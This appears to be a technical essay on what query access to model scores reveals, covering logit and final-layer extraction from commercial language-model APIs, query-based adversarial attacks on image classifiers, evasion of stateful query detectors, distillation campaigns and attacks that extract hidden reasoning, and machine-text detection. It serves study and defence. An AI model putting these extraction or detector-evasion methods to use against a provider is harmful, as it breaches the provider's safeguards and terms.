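Measuring all 100,000 tokens one at a time would take 1.5 million queries for a single prompt. Carlini and colleagues reduced this number by biasing many tokens at once. OpenAI's interface allowed biases on up to 300 tokens per query, so each reply could identify one of about 300 candidates and provide up to 8.2 bits of information instead of 1. If the model returns token k, then k's logit plus its bias must be at least as large as that of every other token, and the user collects these inequalities until they determine all the logits. The best version took 3.7 queries per logit and recovered about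 18 bits of precision. Carlini and colleagues derive a formula that puts the minimum for any method at about 3.0 queries per logit at that precision, if the logits are spread evenly over a range of 100.

Combining a bias with log-probabilities takes even fewer queries. If the interface returns the top five log-probabilities, the user can bias four chosen tokens so that they join the original top token in the top five. Subtracting the bias and the top token's log-probability from each chosen token's reported log-probability gives the difference between that token's logit and the top token's. The user therefore learns four logits per query, or 0.25 queries per logit.

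A user who sees only one token's log-probability can still work out the probabilities of others by changing their logits. In the example with logits of 2, 1 and 0, "yes" has a log-probability of −0.41. If the user lowers the logit of "maybe" by 1, "yes" rises to −0.35, because "maybe" now takes a smaller share of the total. The user can calculate from this rise that "maybe" originally had a probability of 0.09, which the interface never displayed. Carlini and colleagues found this method less precise, at about 6 bits, because it depends on small differences between reported numbers.

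### One threshold per example

Binary search recovers individual scores, but some questions, such as whether a classifier is calibrated, are about averages over many inputs. If a classifier is calibrated, then about 80% of the cases to which it gives a probability of 80%, for instance, turn out to be positive. Plaud, Saillenfest and colleagues (2026) show in *Evaluating and Recalibrating Probabilistic Classifiers from One-Bit Threshold Queries* that a user can check calibration with only one bit per example.

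In one method, researchers ask a language model a true-or-false question and tell it to reply with A or B. They add a large bias to the logits of both letters so that the model outputs only one of them. They then add a further bias of −log(t/(1 − t)) to the letter that means "true", which sets a threshold t. For t = 0.9, this lowers the letter's logit by about 2.2, so the model outputs it only if "true" originally had at least 90% of the combined probability of the two answers.

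Each example is tested against only one threshold, which varies between examples. Subtracting the share of examples above 0.9 from the share above 0.8 estimates the share in between, even though no example was tested against both. Repeating the subtraction while counting only the true examples makes it possible to estimate how often examples in that range are true, without revealing any example's score.

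Without scores, the upper bound on the squared error of the calibration estimate falls more slowly as the number of examples N grows, in proportion to N^(−2/5) rather than N^(−2/3). At these rates, cutting the squared error to a tenth takes about 316 times as many examples without scores and about 32 times as many with them. Plaud and colleagues leave open whether a better one-bit method could narrow this gap.

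How much is lost also depends on what the user wants to measure. The Brier score is the squared difference between the predicted probability and the outcome. Estimating it from one bit per example, with thresholds drawn uniformly between 0 and 1, adds at most 1/3 to the variance per example. Log-loss is the negative logarithm of the probability given to the correct answer. Estimating it the same way adds variance that has no upper limit and is about 78 for an example where the model gave the correct answer a probability of 1%. Drawing more thresholds close to 0 and 1 makes the estimate much more stable when a model is often confidently wrong.

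One bit per example also worked well for correcting overconfidence. Temperature scaling multiplies all of a classifier's logit gaps by one constant, chosen to minimise log-loss on examples with known answers. Fitted on 1,024 questions, the one-bit version achieved on average over 98% of the improvement that full scores allowed. A binary search like Carlini and colleagues' needed about five or six queries per example to do as well.

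Plaud and colleagues ran these tests on four open-weight models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, not on a commercial interface. They checked 4,000 real biased queries, all of which gave the correct bit, and simulated the rest from stored scores. The method could do worse on a live service that changes its model or doesn't always return the top token. It also covers only two-way questions and needs a bias setting. Within those limits, lacking scores is much less of a problem for users measuring how well a model's confidence matches its accuracy than for users who need the score for one particular input.

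### Why complete logits expose the network's structure

Complete logits also reveal something about the network that no single score does, because the final layer computes them as z = Wg, where W is the final matrix and g is the hidden state (the last list of activations). W has one row for each of the l tokens in the vocabulary and one column for each of the h numbers in g. In large language models, h is much smaller than l. Llama models, for example, had a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens and values of h between 4,096 and 8,192.

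Suppose, for example, that a network has three tokens but only two numbers in its hidden state, a and b, and its logits are a for "yes", b for "no" and a + b for "maybe". One prompt might give (2, 1, 3) and another (0, 4, 4). The third logit is always the sum of the other two, so every list of logits lies on the same plane in three-dimensional space. A user who collects enough lists will notice that each new one is a weighted sum of two earlier ones, and can conclude that the hidden state has two dimensions.

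The user puts the logits from n prompts side by side in a matrix Q. Since Q = WH, where the columns of H are the hidden states, the rank of Q (its largest number of linearly independent columns) can't exceed h. The rank equals h once the user has tried enough varied prompts, provided W has rank h. Logits for more than h tokens are enough, so the user doesn't need them for the whole vocabulary.

Rounding errors make the columns of Q slightly independent even when they shouldn't be, so Carlini and colleagues compute Q's singular values, which measure how far the data extend in each direction. Real directions have large singular values and rounding errors produce tiny ones, so the number of values before the sharp drop gives h. For Pythia 1.4B, an open model with a hidden dimension of 2,048, the drop appeared once they had sent slightly more than 2,048 queries. The method came within one of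 the true dimension on five of six open models. On the sixth, GPT-2 Small, it found 757 dimensions instead of 768, because the model effectively uses only 757 at its default precision.

The same calculation recovers W only up to multiplication by an unknown h × h matrix G. If a provider replaced W with WG and each hidden state g with G⁻¹g, the logits would stay the same. Carlini and colleagues prove that no one can recover W exactly from a transformer's logits, however many they collect.

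This structure also lowers the earlier figure of 1.5 million bits. For a user who already knows W, a list of 100,000 logits contains only h independent numbers. If h is 4,096 and each number has 15 bits, the list carries about 61,000 bits, which is still about 3,700 times the maximum for one token.

### Extracting a layer from commercial models in 2024

With OpenAI's permission, Carlini and colleagues applied the rank argument to five OpenAI models available on 1 January 2024. The interface didn't return complete logits, so they first reconstructed them from the top five log-probabilities and the bias setting.

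| Model | Hidden dimension | Cost of finding the dimension | Cost of recovering the final matrix |
|---|---|---|---|
| ada | 1,024 | $1 | $4 |
| babbage | 2,048 | $2 | $12 |
| babbage-002 | 1,536 | $2 | $12 (estimate) |
| gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct | Withheld | $200 | $2,000 (estimate) |
| gpt-3.5-turbo-1106 | Withheld | $800 | $8,000 (estimate) |

OpenAI confirmed that all five dimensions were correct and asked Carlini and colleagues not to publish the two GPT-3.5 dimensions. To protect the other three models' weights, the researchers extracted the full matrix only from ada and babbage. The recovered weights were nearly identical to the real ones after alignment by an h × h matrix. The costs come from the paper's results table, which is more specific than the abstract's figure of under $2,000 for "gpt-3.5-turbo".

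Carlini and colleagues could also tell from the logits of ada and babbage that both models used LayerNorm. Transformers usually rescale the hidden state just before the final layer, and LayerNorm, one common method, first subtracts the average of the state's entries. This removes one dimension, which is visible in the singular values.

The researchers still recovered only a small part of each network. They saw no obvious way to extend the attack beyond the last layer, because the earlier layers are nonlinear, and they saw no immediate practical consequences of knowing the last layer. The result mattered more because it showed that ordinary customers could extract exact parameters that a model's owner had kept secret.

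Both OpenAI and Google changed their interfaces after Carlini and colleagues reported the attack. In 2024, OpenAI stopped the bias setting from affecting the top log-probabilities, which blocked the cheaper methods. In 2023 it had already stopped giving customers log-probabilities for the tokens of their own prompts. The binary search still worked after the 2024 change because it reads only the top token, but Carlini and colleagues estimated that the attack costs about a tenth as much for a user who has both bias and log-probabilities.

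They also considered defences that keep both settings. A provider can add noise to the logits, which makes them somewhat less useful. It can also widen the final matrix after training and feed random numbers into the extra dimensions. In a test, this made GPT-2 Small appear to have 1,024 dimensions instead of 768. Storing the weights at lower precision didn't help. With Llama 7B compressed to 8 or 4 bits per weight, the attack found the same dimension with the same number of queries.

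Carlini and colleagues credit Finlayson and others with discovering the weakness independently around the same time. In 2026, Plaud and colleagues drew on the same bias technique to evaluate a model's confidence rather than to extract its weights.

### What money can buy

Carlini and colleagues paid about $200 for up to 40 million very short queries to gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct, or about $5 per million, which gives a rough idea of what sampling costs. At that rate, estimating a token probability of 0.5 to within 10% costs a twentieth of a cent, and a probability of 0.01 costs about 5 cents. For common tokens, withholding scores therefore adds little expense for a determined user. Sampling costs more when prompts are long or when the provider charges for reasoning before every answer.

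At the same rate, estimating a probability of 0.000001 would cost about $500 for one token at one position. A user who only wants to know whether a change of prompt has made the token more likely needs less precision, but distinguishing one in a million from two in a million at two standard deviations still takes about 12 million samples for each prompt. Finding the hidden dimension of a network the size of ada this way would take more than 1,024 prompts and, if some of the necessary tokens had a probability of 0.000001, about 100 billion samples in all. At ada's price, those samples would cost about $50,000, compared with the $1 that Carlini and colleagues spent, and the estimates would probably still be too noisy to show the drop in the singular values.

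A bias setting makes most of these samples unnecessary. If a provider withholds log-probabilities but accepts a bias, measuring a logit gap takes only about 15 queries, compared with one when log-probabilities are available. If the provider withdraws the bias too, the user can only sample. Carlini and colleagues warn that other settings, such as an unrestricted temperature, could still leak logits. Suppose a model had only two tokens, one of them with a probability of 0.000001. Doubling the temperature would raise that probability to about 0.001, and the user could measure the logit gap to within 0.1 with about 400,000 samples instead of 100 million. In a real vocabulary the gain is smaller, because a higher temperature makes all the other unlikely tokens more common too. If the provider fixes the temperature and drops the least likely tokens before sampling, those tokens never appear in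 the output, so sampling cannot reveal their logits.

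## Attacks that use only queries, and what withholding scores does to them

Most attackers want an input that makes the target model go wrong, and they use the reply to each query to decide what to try next. Researchers worked out how such searches behave mostly in 2017 and 2018, on image classifiers, which take a list of pixel values and return a score for each class, such as "cat" or "bus". The attacker looks for an adversarial example, which is an image that the classifier gets wrong because of changes people hardly notice. The attack is untargeted if any wrong class will do, and targeted if the attacker needs a particular one.

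### Following the slope of a score

Suppose an image consisted of a single number, x, and let f(x) be the probability that the classifier gives to "cat". The attacker wants to push this below 0.5, where the label changes to "dog". Two queries, a small distance d on either side of x, give an estimate of the slope:

(f(x + d) − f(x − d)) / 2d

If d is 0.005 and the probability falls from 0.80 at the lower point to 0.79 at the upper one, the slope is −0.01/0.01, or −1. The attacker knows to increase x and can guess that the label will change after x rises by about 0.3 if the slope stays the same.

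An attacker who sees only labels gets "cat" both times. If "cat" counts as 1 and "dog" as 0, the difference is zero, and so is the estimated slope. The estimate is nonzero only if the two points lie on opposite sides of the boundary between the labels, which requires x to be within 0.005 of that boundary.

A real image has many pixels, so the attacker also has to choose a direction u, a list of how much to change each pixel value. The estimate becomes (f(x + du) − f(x − du)) / (2d). The simplest choice is to change one value at a time, but the image classifier Inception-v3 takes images of 299 by 299 pixels with three colour values each, or 268,203 values in total. Estimating every slope once would take 536,406 queries, two per value, and an attack may need hundreds of such rounds.

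*ZOO* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2017) reduced the number of queries by updating only 128 randomly chosen values per round. For large images, it began with a coarse 32-by-32 pattern of changes, with only 3,072 values. On 150 photographs from ImageNet, a large public collection, the untargeted attack succeeded 88.9% of the time within 1,500 rounds, or about 384,000 queries, using two queries to estimate each slope. A white-box attack succeeded every time and needed smaller changes.

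They also tried a deliberately hard case, in which they altered a photograph that the classifier labelled "bagel" with 97% confidence to make it output "grand piano", which started with a probability of 0.0006%. They refined the pattern in stages and concentrated on the regions that had changed most. "Grand piano" first became the top label in round 15,227, after about 3.9 million queries, with a probability of just over 0.6%.

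Chen and colleagues based their search on an existing white-box attack that uses the gap between the target class's logit and the highest other logit. They regarded logits as internal to the network, so to make the attack black-box they replaced each logit with the logarithm of that class's probability. But the gaps between log-probabilities are the same as the gaps between logits, so apart from rounding, their distinction between white-box logits and black-box probabilities made no difference to what the attacker learned.

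*Black-box Adversarial Attacks with Limited Queries and Information* (Ilyas, Engstrom and colleagues, 2018) uses scores to estimate the gradient with fewer queries. The method adds random noise to all the pixels at once, subtracts the same noise from the original image, and compares the scores of the two resulting images. It does this for 25 random patterns, weights each pattern by its slope, and adds the results. The sum is a rough estimate of the gradient, but it is good enough to choose the next step, and it takes 50 queries instead of 536,406.

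### Searching along the boundary with labels

In one dimension, an attacker who sees only labels can still find the decision boundary with few queries. If x = 1 gives "cat" and x = 2 gives "dog", ten queries that each halve the interval will locate the boundary to within 0.001. In an image with 268,203 values, the same procedure finds only one point on the boundary, along one line. The boundary is a surface, and most of its points are images that look nothing like the original. The attacker needs a point close to the original, and a single label does not show which direction to search.

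*Decision-Based Adversarial Attacks* (Brendel, Rauber and Bethge, 2017) introduced the Boundary Attack, which moves along the model's decision boundary. It starts from an image that already has a wrong label, such as random noise or, for a targeted attack, a photograph of the target class. At each step it makes a random sideways move that keeps the same distance from the original image. If the label is still wrong, it makes a small move towards the original. It keeps only the moves that leave the label wrong. The attack adjusts the size of its sideways moves so that about half of them succeed. If far fewer succeed, the moves are too long for the boundary to be roughly flat over that distance.

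Against the ResNet-50 network, the attack took an average of 1.2 million queries over 20 images. A strong white-box attack changed the images by a similar amount using 16,000 queries and 16,000 gradient computations. An attacker who only wants the changes to be hard to see can stop much earlier. In one example, a picture that started as a dalmatian clearly looked like a cat to people after about 10,000 queries, while the classifier still labelled it a dalmatian.

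Brendel and colleagues also attacked two commercial classifiers from Clarifai, one for brand names and one for celebrities. The interface returned confidence scores, but the attack did not use them. They found adversarial examples for both classifiers, though most needed larger changes than those for the research models, and some had slightly noticeable noise.

Ilyas and colleagues instead made a score out of labels. They added slight random noise to the image 50 times and used the share of noisy copies labelled as the target class to estimate how robustly the image belonged to that class. The noise was needed because a classifier normally gives the same label each time it sees the same image. The share falls gradually as an image gets closer to the class boundary, where slight noise changes the label more often, so they could estimate the share's slope as they would a probability's.

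### The price of each missing score

Ilyas and colleagues compared attacks on one classifier, Inception-v3, at three levels of access. Each attack had a randomly chosen target class and could change no pixel value by more than 0.05.

| What the attacker sees | Images tested | Success rate | Median queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probabilities of all classes | 1,000 | 99.2% | 11,550 |
| The top label and its probability | 1,000 | 93.6% | 49,624 |
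| The top label only | 100 | 90% | 2.7 million |

Cutting the list of scores from 1,000 classes to one meant the attack needed about four times as many queries. Removing the last score multiplied the number of queries by another 54, almost entirely because the attacker needs 50 noisy copies of an input to replace one reading of a real score. A provider that returns only its top score therefore still gives attackers most of what this kind of search needs.

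A single score was enough because Ilyas and colleagues started from a photograph of the target class and moved it gradually towards the original image, keeping the target class ranked first so that its score remained visible. If they had started from the original image, the interface would have reported only the probability of the original class, not the target's.

The same method worked on Google's Cloud Vision, a commercial system that gave incomplete scores. It returned a varying number of labels, with confidence values that seemed to be neither probabilities nor logits, and Google did not publish a full list of classes. Ilyas and colleagues started from a photograph of a dog and produced a picture that looked like a group of skiers but that Google's classifier labelled "dog" with a score of 91%.

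Clarifai charged at least $2.40 per thousand queries for one of its classifiers at the time, after an initial allowance. At that rate, the median attack in the table would have cost about $28 with all the scores, $119 with one score and $6,500 with none. Withholding all scores made the attack more than 200 times as expensive, but it still succeeded on nine images out of ten.

These numbers are for particular algorithms, and later ones need fewer queries. *ADBA* (2024) presents a label-only attack that compares possible directions without locating the boundary exactly in each. Suppose the label changes after a distance of 0.3 in one direction and 0.6 in another. Measuring both distances by repeated halving takes many queries, but testing both directions at a distance of 0.4 takes two. The label changes only in the first, so that direction is better. A provider that relied on the 2018 figure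 for label-only attacks would overestimate its protection. When a language model's scores are withheld, a token bias can reduce the number of extra queries much further, as the binary searches for logits showed.

### Transfer from a surrogate

An attacker can also avoid most of the searching by using a surrogate model. In the version Chen and colleagues tested, the attacker sends a small set of images to the target, trains a new network on the labels it returns, and uses the new network's gradients to build adversarial examples. Networks that learn the same task often make similar mistakes, so some of these examples also fool the target.

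Chen and colleagues compared this method with their own score-based search on MNIST (handwritten digits) and CIFAR-10 (small photographs). For each method, the table gives the better result of the two variants they tried.

| Task | Transfer from a surrogate | Search with scores |
|---|---|---|
| Digits, any wrong class | 40.6% | 100% |
| Digits, chosen class | 26.7% | 98.9% |
| Photographs, any wrong class | 76.1% | 100% |
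| Photographs, chosen class | 11.5% | 97.0% |

Transfer did worst when the attacker needed a particular class. The surrogate also had the same design as the target, which an outsider would not usually know, so a real attacker with the same amount of data might do even worse. But the researchers trained the surrogate from only 150 starting images, and an attacker with more data or several surrogates has better chances. Brendel and colleagues cite success rates of up to 100% in some scenarios for examples built on a group of surrogates.

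Some transfer attacks send no queries until the example is finished. Ilyas and colleagues describe one that used several networks trained on ImageNet to attack a Clarifai classifier, where 18% of the targeted examples worked. That rate is good for an attacker who can use any of a large number of images, because each attempt takes a single query and about one in six will succeed, but it is poor for one who must alter a specific image.

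Withholding scores does nothing against this attack, since it doesn't use them. But Brendel and colleagues report that training a classifier on adversarial examples from several surrogates was highly successful against transfer attacks in a 2017 competition.

### What a failed attack shows

An attack can fail because the model is robust or because the attack is too weak, and the failure alone doesn't show which. Brendel and colleagues illustrate this with defensive distillation, a defence researchers once considered promising. The defender trains one network on the task with a high softmax temperature, T, then trains a second network of the same design on the first one's probabilities at the same temperature, and runs the second network at a temperature of 1.

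Training at a high temperature makes the second network's logits about T times as large as usual. If T is 50, an ordinary gap of 4 between two logits becomes 200, and the less likely class has a probability of about 10⁻⁸⁷. Common number formats round this to zero. The reported probabilities are then exactly 1 and 0, and they stay there when a pixel changes slightly, so the estimated slope is zero even though the logits are still moving. (This is the case where rounding separates probabilities from logits.)

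Gradient-based attacks on these networks at first succeeded only 0.5% of the time, down from nearly 100%. When researchers applied the same attacks to the logits, they again succeeded almost 100% of the time. Brendel and colleagues then tried the Boundary Attack, which reads neither logits nor probabilities. On the digit classifier, it needed changes only slightly larger than on an undefended network. On the small-photograph classifier, the changes were about twice as large, measured by squared pixel differences. In this case, a label-only attack succeeded where a simple white-box attack had failed.

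Randomness can mislead testers in a similar way. When a classifier adds noise to its computation, the difference between two nearby scores becomes unreliable, which hampers a search that uses such differences to estimate a gradient. Adversarial examples may still exist, and a method that doesn't depend on small differences in score may find them.

The safeguards of language models have a similar record. Nasr and colleagues reported in October 2025 that adaptive attacks, which are tailored to the defence they target, beat 12 published defences, with success rates above 90% against most of them.

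A red team should therefore report its access tier and query budget along with its result. With 50,000 queries per image, a team using the label-only attack of Ilyas and colleagues would have failed on most images, while a team that could see all the scores would have succeeded on most of them against the same classifier. The team should also report any surrogate it used and whether the provider had exempted its accounts from rate limits and bans. Without these details, readers can infer little from a low success rate about what a better-equipped attacker could do.

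### Detecting the search

A defender can look for the many queries these attacks need. The two queries that measure a slope are nearly identical, and a search sends thousands of such pairs, which few ordinary customers do. *Stateful Detection of Black-Box Adversarial Attacks* (2019) proposes that a provider remember past queries and look for signs that someone is constructing an adversarial example, instead of judging each input separately. Transfer attacks don't need such a series of queries, so the proposal combines detection with a separate defence against them.

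*Blacklight* (2020) describes a version meant to run with little computation on large services. The system computes a compact, partly random fingerprint for each query and flags queries whose fingerprints are too similar to earlier ones. In tests on image classifiers, it often detected attacks after a handful of queries, though they needed several thousand to succeed. *Blacklight* also simulates attackers that receive a perfect gradient with every query, which makes them far more efficient than any known at the time. The system detected all of those that imitated one white-box method and 81% of those that imitated another.

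Later work was less favourable. *Theoretically Principled Trade-off for Stateful Defenses against Query-Based Black-Box Attacks* (Hooda, Mangaokar and colleagues, 2023) derived upper limits on how many attacks a broad class of these detectors can catch at a given rate of false alarms. An attacker can evade a detector that flags only near-identical images by making larger changes between queries, though this gives rougher slope estimates. Flagging images that are merely similar would also catch a customer who uploads ten photographs of the same product. *Stateful Defenses for Machine Learning Models Are Not Yet Secure* (2023) also concluded that such systems were still insecure.

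Detection and withholding scores still work better together than alone. A search that takes millions of queries gives a detector many more chances to catch it than one that takes 11,550, and a provider that bans accounts makes each query more expensive. But the provider has to link queries from different accounts to the same search, and companies that sell language models have had the most trouble with this step.

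### Copying a model through its text

In a distillation campaign, a customer collects large numbers of good answers from a model and trains another model on them, whereas the attacks above look for an input that makes the target fail. Anthropic accused three Chinese AI companies of doing this to its Claude models in violation of its terms (*Detecting and preventing distillation attacks*, February 2026). By Anthropic's count, the companies generated over 16 million exchanges through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts.

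| Company | Exchanges, according to Anthropic | Capabilities sought |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | Reasoning, grading of answers, rewording of politically sensitive replies |
| Moonshot AI | Over 3.4 million | Tool use, coding, data analysis, computer use, computer vision |
| MiniMax | Over 13 million | Coding and tool use |

Claude's API does not return log-probabilities, so these exchanges gave the companies text without scores. Scores would be useful for distillation, because a full list shows the student model how the teacher ranked every possible next token. The campaigns suggest that developers consider text worth collecting even without them. According to Anthropic, DeepSeek also had Claude grade answers against a set of criteria, to use the grades as a training signal. Withholding logits does not block this method, because the grades are part of the reply text.

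The totals average about 670 exchanges per account, which would be unremarkable for a business customer. Anthropic writes that a typical prompt looked harmless by itself and that the pattern showed only across tens of thousands of variations from hundreds of coordinated accounts. It also looked at shared payment methods, synchronised timing and technical data about the requests. One network of resellers ran more than 20,000 accounts at once and mixed the distillation traffic with requests from unrelated customers. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to it within 24 hours.

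These are Anthropic's figures about its competitors, and it uses them in the same post to argue for export controls on advanced chips. They also measure how much text the companies collected, not how much their models improved. The newsletter Interconnects calls quantity "a pretty crude way to measure impact" and notes that a teacher's outputs sometimes make a student model worse. Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI says actors linked to China-based Moonshot AI spearheaded a campaign* reports that Moonshot denied in July 2026 that its Kimi K3 model came from distillation.

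A controlled experiment gives better evidence of what text can transfer. In November 2026, OpenAI's *Combatting adversarial distillation* described an internal study in which copies of one student model learned from a stronger teacher. One student saw what a customer normally sees, which is final answers, summaries of the reasoning and interactions with tools. The other also saw the teacher's exact reasoning. The Spanish outlet OKDIARIO's *OpenAI dice que intentan copiar el razonamiento interno de sus modelos* reports that the student with the exact reasoning usually did better after the first stage of training. After further training, it did better only when it could use the largest amount of computing tested, and the other student did better with less. OpenAI concludes that protecting the reasoning may limit the transfer of cyberattack skills. But its results also suggest that the text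 customers already see is strong training material, and a provider can't withhold answers from paying customers.

### Withholding the reasoning text

Both companies have nevertheless focused their defences on reasoning. The Tribune's *Anthropic strengthens defences against distillation attacks against Claude* quotes Anthropic calling transcripts of Claude's reasoning the "most valuable kind of data" for distillers. In October 2026, Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* reported early evidence that new safeguards had cut the data distillers harvested by around 90 to 99%.

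Anthropic protects its models' reasoning in three ways. It restricts how reasoning can move between accounts and models, so older models with weaker protections, for example, can no longer read reasoning from newer ones. It also runs two classifiers in sequence to detect attempts to extract the reasoning. Finally, KultureGeek's *Anthropic dit avoir réduit de 90 à 99 % les attaques* reports that Anthropic bans or limits persistent offenders and, since 24 September, has charged for some of the requests it blocks. Charging for blocked requests makes repeated probing more expensive, and withholding scores does the same to a search.

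Anthropic says distillers now extract 10 to 100 times fewer reasoning tokens, according to *New safeguards sharply reduce AI distillation attacks*, a Reuters report in The Straits Times. The figure doesn't measure how many ordinary answers they collect. KultureGeek notes that Anthropic took the measurements itself, without an independent audit, and only on its own platform. Attackers may have moved to other providers. Anthropic also says it has turned away trillions of tokens of paid traffic. At its stated false positive rate of under 0.1%, the safeguards could still block up to 1,000 of every million legitimate requests.

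Attackers can also extract text that a provider withholds. OpenAI detected about 16,000 requests from over 4,000 users on 24 and 25 July 2026 that tried to extract hidden reasoning from its models, according to Tom's Hardware. OpenAI did not say how many succeeded. In its later tests, automated attackers recovered reasoning from an earlier request 54.0% of the time against GPT-6 Astra with its original safeguards, and 0.2% of the time against GPT-6.2 Astra with the new ones. For reasoning from the current request, the rate fell from 22.9% to 0.9%, according to OKDIARIO. The original GPT-6 Astra was supposed to show customers only answers and summaries, but an attacker using the same interface could often read more. Defining an access tier by what an interface is supposed to return may therefore understate what a determined user can get from it.

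## Detection by scoring a given text: machine-written text and training data

In some tasks the text is fixed from the start, unlike in attacks, where the attacker searches for an input that makes a model fail. A teacher may want to know whether a language model wrote an essay, or a novelist whether a developer trained a model on her book. Researchers approach both questions largely by measuring the probability a model assigns to each token in the text.

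Anyone who runs the model can score a given text in one pass through the network. Label-only access doesn't provide the score directly, because the user sees only sampled tokens, and sampling seldom picks the unlikely tokens in the text.

Commercial interfaces that return log-probabilities are often inadequate for scoring a given text, too. They mostly return them for tokens the model generates, and OpenAI stopped returning them for customers' own prompts in 2023. To score a 500-token essay through such an interface, a user has to send the essay's first token, then its first two, and so on, and check each time whether the essay's next token is on the list of top alternatives. That takes about 500 queries, and the least likely tokens won't be on the lists.

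### One statistic for both questions

Koike, Dugan and colleagues (2025), in *Machine Text Detectors are Membership Inference Attacks*, prove that under ideal conditions the best test is the same for both tasks. It uses the likelihood ratio

Λ(x) = P_M(x) / P_Q(x)

where P_M(x) is the probability that the model gives the text x, and P_Q(x) is the probability that people would write it. For machine-written text, this follows from a standard result in statistics, the Neyman–Pearson lemma: no other test catches more cases at the same rate of false alarms. For membership inference, the proof assumes a model with unlimited capacity that fits its training data perfectly. Real models usually see each text only once in training, and Koike and colleagues accept that other statistics may then do better.

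Nobody knows P_Q, so every practical method needs a substitute for it. Some use a second language model, and others use altered versions of the text. Koike and colleagues ran 15 methods on both tasks and ranked them on each. The two rankings had a correlation of 0.66, where 1 would mean identical order. Binoculars, a detector of machine-written text, had the best average on both tasks. It divides how improbable the text is under one model by how improbable a second model's predictions for the same text are under the first model.

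The overlap also means that a test for one kind of text can wrongly flag the other. A high ratio may mean that the model wrote the text or that it memorised the text in training. Koike and colleagues cite earlier work in which membership tests often mistook machine-written text for training data. A detector of machine-written text could likewise flag a famous human-written passage that the model has memorised.

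The proof also implies a limit on any detector's accuracy. With equal numbers of human and machine texts, the best possible accuracy exceeds 50% by at most √(D/8), where D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how much the model's distribution of texts differs from the human one. If each token added 0.001 to D, an 80-token text would have a D of 0.08, and no test could be right more than 60% of the time. For 800 tokens, the limit would be about 82%. Short texts by a model that imitates people well are therefore hard to detect, even with perfect scores.

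### From likelihood to curvature

The simplest detector averages the log-probabilities of a text's tokens and flags texts with high averages as machine-written. But the average depends on the topic as well as the author. Suppose a machine-written abstract on a rare disease has a total log-probability of −300, and a human letter of the same length about the weather has −250. The letter has the higher average, and so looks more machine-like, because its subject is more predictable.

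DetectGPT, which Mitchell and colleagues proposed in 2023, compares each text with slightly altered copies of itself. A separate model, T5-3B, fills in words that the program has blanked out, and the detector computes

d(x) = log P_M(x) − average of log P_M(x̃)

over the altered copies x̃. If the copies of the abstract average −320 and those of the letter average −253, the differences are 20 and 3, and the abstract now stands out. The idea is that a model's own text lies near a local peak of its probability function, so almost any change makes it less probable. A person's wording has no particular reason to lie on such a peak. At a peak the function curves downwards in every direction, which is why researchers call the statistic "probability curvature".

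DetectGPT is slow because the model must score every copy. Fast-DetectGPT keeps the original text and compares each token with others that could have stood in its place. In the earlier example, with logits of 2, 1 and 0 for "yes", "no" and "maybe", the average log-probability of a token drawn from the distribution is about −0.83. If the text has "yes" at this position, its log-probability of −0.41 is 0.42 above the average. The log-probability of "maybe" would be 1.58 below it. The detector adds up these differences over the whole text and divides the total by its expected spread.

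Text sampled from the scoring model at a temperature of 1 scores near zero on average. Text sampled at a lower temperature scores higher, while human text tends to score below zero because people choose unlikely tokens more often. Computing the score takes one pass through the network, but it uses the probability of every token in the vocabulary at each position, so a list of the top five gives only an approximation.

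Some detectors don't use scores. DNA-GPT cuts a text short, has a model write a new ending, and counts the word sequences that the new ending shares with the original one. Others ask a model to revise the text, on the assumption that models change their own writing less than they change a person's.

### Tuning a surrogate when the scores are closed

A score-based detector has to use a surrogate model's probabilities for text that may come from ChatGPT or Claude. Zeng and colleagues found that Fast-DetectGPT with a fixed surrogate did noticeably worse on some newer versions of OpenAI's models. Their method, DALD, tunes the surrogate on the source model's replies. It adjusts only a small set of added parameters and leaves the prompts out of the error calculation.

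They tested it on biomedical answers, news articles and stories. They took 150 human-written examples of each kind, gave the source model the first 30 tokens of each example, and had it write a continuation. They report the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which is the chance that a randomly chosen machine text gets a higher score than a randomly chosen human one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1.

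| Source and type of text | GPT-Neo 2.7B, untuned | Llama 2 7B, untuned | Llama 2 7B, tuned (DALD) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT, biomedical | 0.931 | 0.905 | 0.985 |
| GPT-4, biomedical | 0.818 | 0.800 | 0.979 |
| GPT-4, news | 0.914 | 0.707 | 0.995 |
| GPT-4, stories | 0.952 | 0.930 | 0.998 |
| Claude 3 Opus, biomedical | 0.890 | 0.888 | 0.963 |
| Claude 3 Opus, news | 0.983 | 0.914 | 0.987 |
| Claude 3 Opus, stories | 0.945 | 0.925 | 0.998 |

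Outsiders can't compute exactly how much is lost by using a surrogate, since that would require the closed model's own scores, but the gain from tuning the surrogate gives some idea. On GPT-4's news articles, the untuned Llama 2 did at least 0.29 worse than it could after tuning. A larger surrogate isn't necessarily better. Before tuning, Llama 2 did worse than the much smaller GPT-Neo on all seven tests.

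Small differences in these results mean little, because Zeng and colleagues report values from 0.94 to 0.99 in different experiments for the tuned Llama 2 on Claude 3's biomedical answers. When they tuned GPT-Neo instead, its score on those answers rose only from 0.890 to 0.900.

A surrogate tuned only on GPT-4's text also worked on text from ChatGPT and Claude 3, with AUROCs above 0.98. Zeng and colleagues conclude that closed models have similar distributions. If so, the tuned surrogate has mostly learned what chatbot text has in common. This is useful when nobody knows which model wrote a text, but it makes the result weak evidence about any particular model. About 2,000 training examples were enough for the best results.

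The AUROC that Zeng and colleagues call "accuracy" doesn't measure the share of human-written texts that the detector would wrongly flag. That share depends on the threshold, and 150 human texts per category are too few to show that it is very low. Even if a detector flagged none of them, the true rate could still be as high as 2% at 95% confidence. At that rate, a university that checked 10,000 honest essays would wrongly accuse about 200 students.

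### Text detection in 2026

DALD scored lower in later comparisons than in its own tests. Wong, Li and colleagues (2026), in *kNNProxy*, report average AUROCs of 0.893 for Fast-DetectGPT with a fixed surrogate, 0.923 for DALD, and 0.990 for their own method, which they tested on eight recent proprietary models. Their method does not change the surrogate's weights. It stores passages from the source model and the token that followed each one. To score a new text, it finds the stored passages most similar to the current context and mixes the tokens that followed them into the surrogate's probabilities. It needs only text from the source model, which can come from existing collections.

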